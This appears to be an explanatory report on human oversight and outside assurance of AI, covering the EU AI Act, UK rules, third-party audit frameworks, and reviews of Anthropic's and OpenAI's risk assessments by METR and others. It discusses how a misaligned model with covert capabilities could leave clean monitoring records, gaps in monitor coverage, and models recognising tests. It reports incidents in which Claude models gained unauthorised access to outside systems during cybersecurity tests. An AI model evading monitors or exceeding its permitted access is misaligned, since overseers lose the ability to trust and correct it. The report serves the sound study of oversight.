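Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires overseers of a high-risk system to be able to understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that people disagree about which skills, training and authority they need to do this. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

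Under the Act, the design should also help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may achieve little, since learning about the bias had no effect on errors of omission in Skitka's experiment.

Post-market monitoring means collecting and analysing data on a system's performance after its release. The Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to do this for as long as the system is in use. The X-ray supplier would therefore have to look for signs of trouble with the new scanners rather than wait for a hospital to complain.

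A "substantial modification" is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. It requires a new assessment, but changes planned in advance can be exempt, much as under an FDA change control plan. Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that adapted the X-ray model for emergency patients could become legally responsible for much of what the supplier used to do.

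These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, which would probably include the X-ray model if the supplier sold it in the EU.

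#### Britain's rules for cars and hospitals

The Automated Vehicles Act comes closest to a legal remedy for the moral crumple zone. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for most offences arising from how it drives. They must respond if the car signals them to take over, but the car has to give them enough time. The company behind the car commits an offence if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information they need, and the penalty is heavier if someone dies as a result.

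The Act would probably not have protected the driver in Tempe. Its immunity applies only to cars that the government has authorised as self-driving, but Uber was still testing its car and relied on a person to supervise it. The people who oversee the least proven systems therefore keep the most legal responsibility. That gives them a reason to pay attention, but their employer still has a duty to make the job achievable.

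The NHS standards give a central role to a named clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. This requirement partly meets the competence condition, but the standards can't guarantee that the officer has enough time or is free to refuse. Signing a safety case doesn't automatically make the officer personally liable, since a patient would still have to prove negligence and would usually claim against the employer.

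### Trying out third-party assurance

Outside assessors need a common method if their opinions are to be comparable. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) proposes one that examines both how an organisation built a system and how well the system works. An assessor interviews everyone from senior managers to the people the system affects, and collects the data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage of the work on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". One of the four possible overall grades is for inadequate access, so an organisation that withholds its records can't pass by default.

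The researchers tried the framework on two real systems. One was a tool that a large private company had built to label business documents. The researchers interviewed four people who had worked on it, after the company had abandoned it. Managers had wanted to be seen doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. The intended users had little say at the start, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for".

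The other system, which was still being tested, helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of the seven people interviewed, a user of the system, wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, so some knowledge of the early decisions had been lost. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessors should begin while an organisation is still deciding whether to build a system, when mistakes are easier to correct and the people making the decisions are still there.

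Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also assessed the framework after a ten-minute presentation. Most considered it comprehensive and expected trained assessors to find it usable. Some warned that assessors could reach different judgements and that errors could be severe for a high-risk system. One found the framework too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI.

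The experts were much less confident that companies would submit to third-party assurance. One said they couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it, because internal teams know the business and the system better. The process also takes time and money. Kim and colleagues accept that companies currently lack incentives to take part.

This is early evidence that the interviews can reveal organisational problems, but it's weak evidence that the framework makes systems safer. The researchers collected no data, performance records or documentation from either system, so they couldn't test the half of the framework that concerns results. They also didn't interview anyone affected by the housing decisions. A centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, helped fund the work. In the X-ray case, interviews alone might have revealed a rushed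 release, but the assessor would have needed the test log to find the 40 unreadable images.

Kim and colleagues also warn of "performative compliance", in which an organisation goes through an assessment for appearance's sake. A company could prepare its staff for the interviews, improve its paperwork and advertise the grade without changing the system. They suggest studying whether publishing the reports regularly would push companies to make real improvements. Publication would probably help most if each report listed the records the assessor asked for and didn't receive.

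## How AI developers combine automated and human assessment

The companies that build the most capable AI models usually assess their own models, then let outsiders examine some of the work. In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. METR, a non-profit that studies advanced AI agents, reviewed the assessment and published its disagreements.

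### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers models that existed on 15 July 2026, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic asked whether a model working inside an organisation could tamper with its systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Staff identified eight pathways to such harm. Anthropic divides the expected harm from them by the kind of misalignment that would cause it:

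*R* = *R*(known) + *R*(pervasive) + *R*(context).

*R*(known) comes from misalignment that staff have already observed. The other two come from severe misalignment that nobody has found, which could affect a model's behaviour broadly (pervasive) or only in particular situations (context-dependent). Each term is roughly a product:

P(the misalignment exists) × harm if nothing stops it × P(safeguards fail to stop it).

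For known misalignment, the first factor is high, so the argument depends on the other two. Eight numbered claims support the ratings. Claim 1 underlies most of the others, which divide between software and people roughly as follows:

| Claim | What software can contribute | What staff have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Recorded examples of misbehaviour | How serious the examples are |
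| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Results from earlier models, deliberately misaligned test models and alignment tests | Whether the new models resemble the earlier ones |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar results, which are weaker evidence here | Whether a model could complete every step that a catastrophe requires |
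| 5 and 6. Safeguards are likely, or for pervasive misalignment somewhat likely, to prevent a catastrophe | Monitoring records and tests of the monitors | How a misaligned model would act, and how staff would respond |
| 7. The eight pathways are sufficient | Little | Whether anything important is missing |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Little | How difficult it would be, and who would want to do it |

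Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Suppose an aligned model would leave a clean monitoring record with probability 0.95, and a misaligned model that is bad at hiding would do so with probability 0.1. By Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, a clean record then has a weight of 0.85/1.05, or 0.81, as evidence of alignment. If the misaligned model could leave a clean record with probability 0.9, the weight would fall to 0.05/1.85, or 0.03, and the record would be almost worthless as evidence. A clean record is therefore strong evidence of alignment only if Claim 1 is true.

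Part of Claim 5 is a chain of four steps: a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, many would happen in places the monitors cover, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then limit the harm. Tests of the monitors mainly support the third step. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chain would have only about a 66% chance of holding.

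Anthropic expresses its conclusions in words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely", so the formula can't produce the overall rating, and staff had to judge the argument as a whole. They rated the risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic accepts that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

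Anthropic published Claude's own review of the assessment directly after this rating. As with other reviews by language models, staff can check any objections, but approval is much weaker evidence. A misaligned model with strong covert capabilities might also approve the argument, so using Claude's approval to support the rating would assume that Claim 1 is true.

### An incident that the first scan missed

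The limits of automated evidence became clear while Anthropic was preparing material for METR. In July, the company had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. An AI agent had searched for the relevant transcripts but missed a set of them, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

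Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This process found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider search is much better evidence than the first, but it doesn't show how many incidents the process would miss. Finding all four known cases is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47% at 95% confidence. Incidents that people have already found may also be easier to detect than the rest. Planted examples or a random sample of unflagged transcripts would give a better estimate.

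METR's involvement was useful even though METR didn't find the incident, because preparing the records for an outsider made Anthropic's staff look at material that their search had left out.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

In October, three METR researchers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They had less confidence in the safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

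They therefore accepted the top claim but little of the argument for it. This matters for the next model because evidence that the old model was too weak to do much harm would not apply to it, though good evidence about alignment or safeguards might. In Anthropic's formula, limited capability mainly reduces the harm a misaligned model could do. If a new model could do ten times as much harm and nothing else changed, the expected harm would also rise tenfold.

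METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which made its reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other disclosures in the August report raise similar doubts. The Next Web reports that filters intended to block help with biological weapons were off for 133 million contractor chats in a period ending in April 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, also lists a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Neither case shows that a catastrophe was close, but testing how well a monitor or filter works provides no evidence about places where it isn't running.

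Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine the reasoning but not check the records behind it. They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher level of risk. If METR would probably have agreed even if the risk were higher, its agreement adds little to the case for a low rating. Its specific criticisms are more informative because they identify claims that need better evidence.

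### When capability tests become too easy

METR's agreement depended mainly on limited capabilities, so someone has to be able to measure them. This has become harder. A test "saturates" when models score so well that it no longer distinguishes a strong model from a stronger one.

Suppose one model succeeds at 97% of a certain kind of task and another at 99.5%, so the first fails six times as often. On a test of 38 such tasks, the first model has a 31% chance of a perfect score and the second an 83% chance. A perfect score would therefore be weak evidence of which model the assessors had.

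In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. It also misread some detailed instructions, and on a separate research task it made poor choices about what to measure. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tests alone. It concluded from the wider evidence that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR said it would need more time, harder tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

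For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI's effect on Anthropic's research. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten working days of access. The 212 scores provide limited independent evidence because the company under assessment supplied them, and because benchmarks that are all too easy fail in the same way.

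#### Asking the staff

When test results are no longer clear, developers can ask the people who use the models. Anthropic surveyed its staff for its February 2026 report, in which it argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. In a review published in May, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

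A small survey gives only a rough estimate of what all staff think. If 20 randomly chosen employees all said that a model couldn't replace a researcher, up to 14% of the whole staff might still disagree, at 95% confidence. With 19 answers and one blank, the figure is 15%, so counting the blank as a "no" makes little difference. It could matter more if the person left it blank because they were unsure. Even a survey of everyone would measure only what staff believe about the model, which could be wrong.

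People find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a METR survey, 349 technical workers estimated that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR cautions that there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

METR's other main objection was to the argument itself, which concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research. AI could speed up research a great deal, and so add to the risk, well before that point. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The absence of reports is fairly weak evidence, since a company might not announce such a success. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk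 Report* explains that METR still found the conclusion inadequately supported after reviewing Anthropic's planned changes.

#### Has AI doubled the speed of research?

By August, Anthropic was asking whether AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to an article carried by Webull. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

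No test can directly measure how much AI speeds up a company's work, because nobody can observe the same company working without AI. Suppose a team takes three months over a project that would have taken six months two years ago. AI might account for all of the improvement, or some of it might come from more computing power and better software. People have to estimate how much each contributed.

For its November review, METR had much better access, including a private version of the risk report and a lot of other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low. But METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and the additional evidence made its disagreement with Anthropic on this point clearer.

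METR also assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in October. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarises the finding by saying that development was twice as fast as the year before. This doesn't establish whether the company had crossed the threshold in July, because it describes a later date and AI may not account for all of the increase.

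METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't weigh that evidence for themselves. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

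OpenAI has treated a threshold as crossed when it couldn't rule that out. If a developer always does this, METR's finding about July would be enough to trigger a response. This default suits an early warning better than waiting until staff are convinced the threshold has been crossed.

### OpenAI's reviews from training to release

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply safety cases to training itself, covering technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable. A document that meets the guidelines may therefore still fall well short of the standard the term "safety case" suggests.

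In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the evidence should change as a model reaches more people. A model has to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

| Stage | Main safeguards | A question for the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Does the isolation work for this model? |
| Use by staff | Alignment tests and close monitoring | Do the tests resemble the work that staff will give it? |
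| Public release | Protection against misuse and misalignment at scale | Do results from a small group of employees apply to the public? |

The question in each row illustrates what reviewers could ask. Reviewing a model before staff use it is an important change from assessing only the version meant for the public. OpenAI's long-running model caused trouble during internal use, so a review at public release would have come too late.

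OpenAI also continually tests the isolation with its strongest models. As with Claude's review of Anthropic's argument, a weakness the model reports is better evidence than a report of no weaknesses.

Some safeguards are easier to measure. OpenAI says that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Engineers can verify that figure with drills, but it doesn't include the time needed to notice the problem and decide to stop, which may be much longer. For example, Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, and staff found it in August.

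### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

The evaluation company Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who see only the final model can't assess the earlier stages of development. It points out that severe risks may arise long before release, and that many depend on a company's procedures as well as on the model. The final test results are also harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as employees.

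In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) collects many of the pilot's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable | Six people for four months; two public reports |
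| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run; a test of the monitors is also planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December |

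The four projects differ in how far they can act as a check. METR can search for failures that OpenAI hasn't identified, which is a good test of whether the company's own methods miss anything. Goodfire's work may make models safer, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work than an outside assessment. That seems right as long as the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish some findings.

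Critics say that the access falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them.

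This restriction weakens one of the main benefits of working on site. Von Arx says employees help assessors find their blind spots. An employee who worries that a test is inadequate may not want to raise the concern through the employer. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

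Apollo Research can't publish something it learned only from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential to the pilot. Apollo agreed that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

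Transluce's terms include a more serious restriction. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. By Apollo's argument, outsiders most need to examine this kind of model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. The committee could therefore act on a problem with an internal model, but the public might not learn about the problem.

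### Is METR independent enough to be a check?

There are good grounds for objecting that METR's evaluations in September 2026 were not independent. METR wrote the first draft of its summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version, which appeared in Anthropic's documentation. The same terms applied to Claude Opus 5.5. METR was also limited to the tests and information it could obtain during a short period of access.

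METR's (2026) review of Opus 5.5 was also narrow in scope. It examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but didn't try to verify that the company had complied with its own policy thresholds or to assess the model's alignment. A reader who saw METR's name in the documentation could easily assume that it had approved more than it had.

METR received no payment for these evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest. It still needed Anthropic's permission to see the models, and a critical review could make future access harder to get. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so METR doesn't depend on a single developer. But all four companies have a similar interest in deciding what outsiders may see.

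METR's published work is the best reply to the objection. METR said in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and it was at least as critical in October. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic could veto or redact the October review, but made no redactions and didn't cause them to change any conclusions. This shows that METR can publish unwelcome findings, but the veto may still have affected the review, because reviewers may write more cautiously when they know a company can block publication.

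The November terms address part of the objection. METR had far more information, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether important findings depended on the missing material, so readers at least know where evidence is missing. Transluce has a similar right to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused. It can also take disputes to the board committee, including when the staff it is assessing refuse to cooperate.

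Under these agreements, the developer still controls who gets access and what they can see. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides each request for more access. More access also does not guarantee that the records are complete. In a 2025 pilot review of Anthropic's claims, METR had to assume that many of the company's answers were given in good faith, and warned that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review. Records can also be incomplete by mistake, as happened with the missed transcripts in 2026. To check for either problem, an assessor would need to choose some records itself from a list the developer had not filtered.
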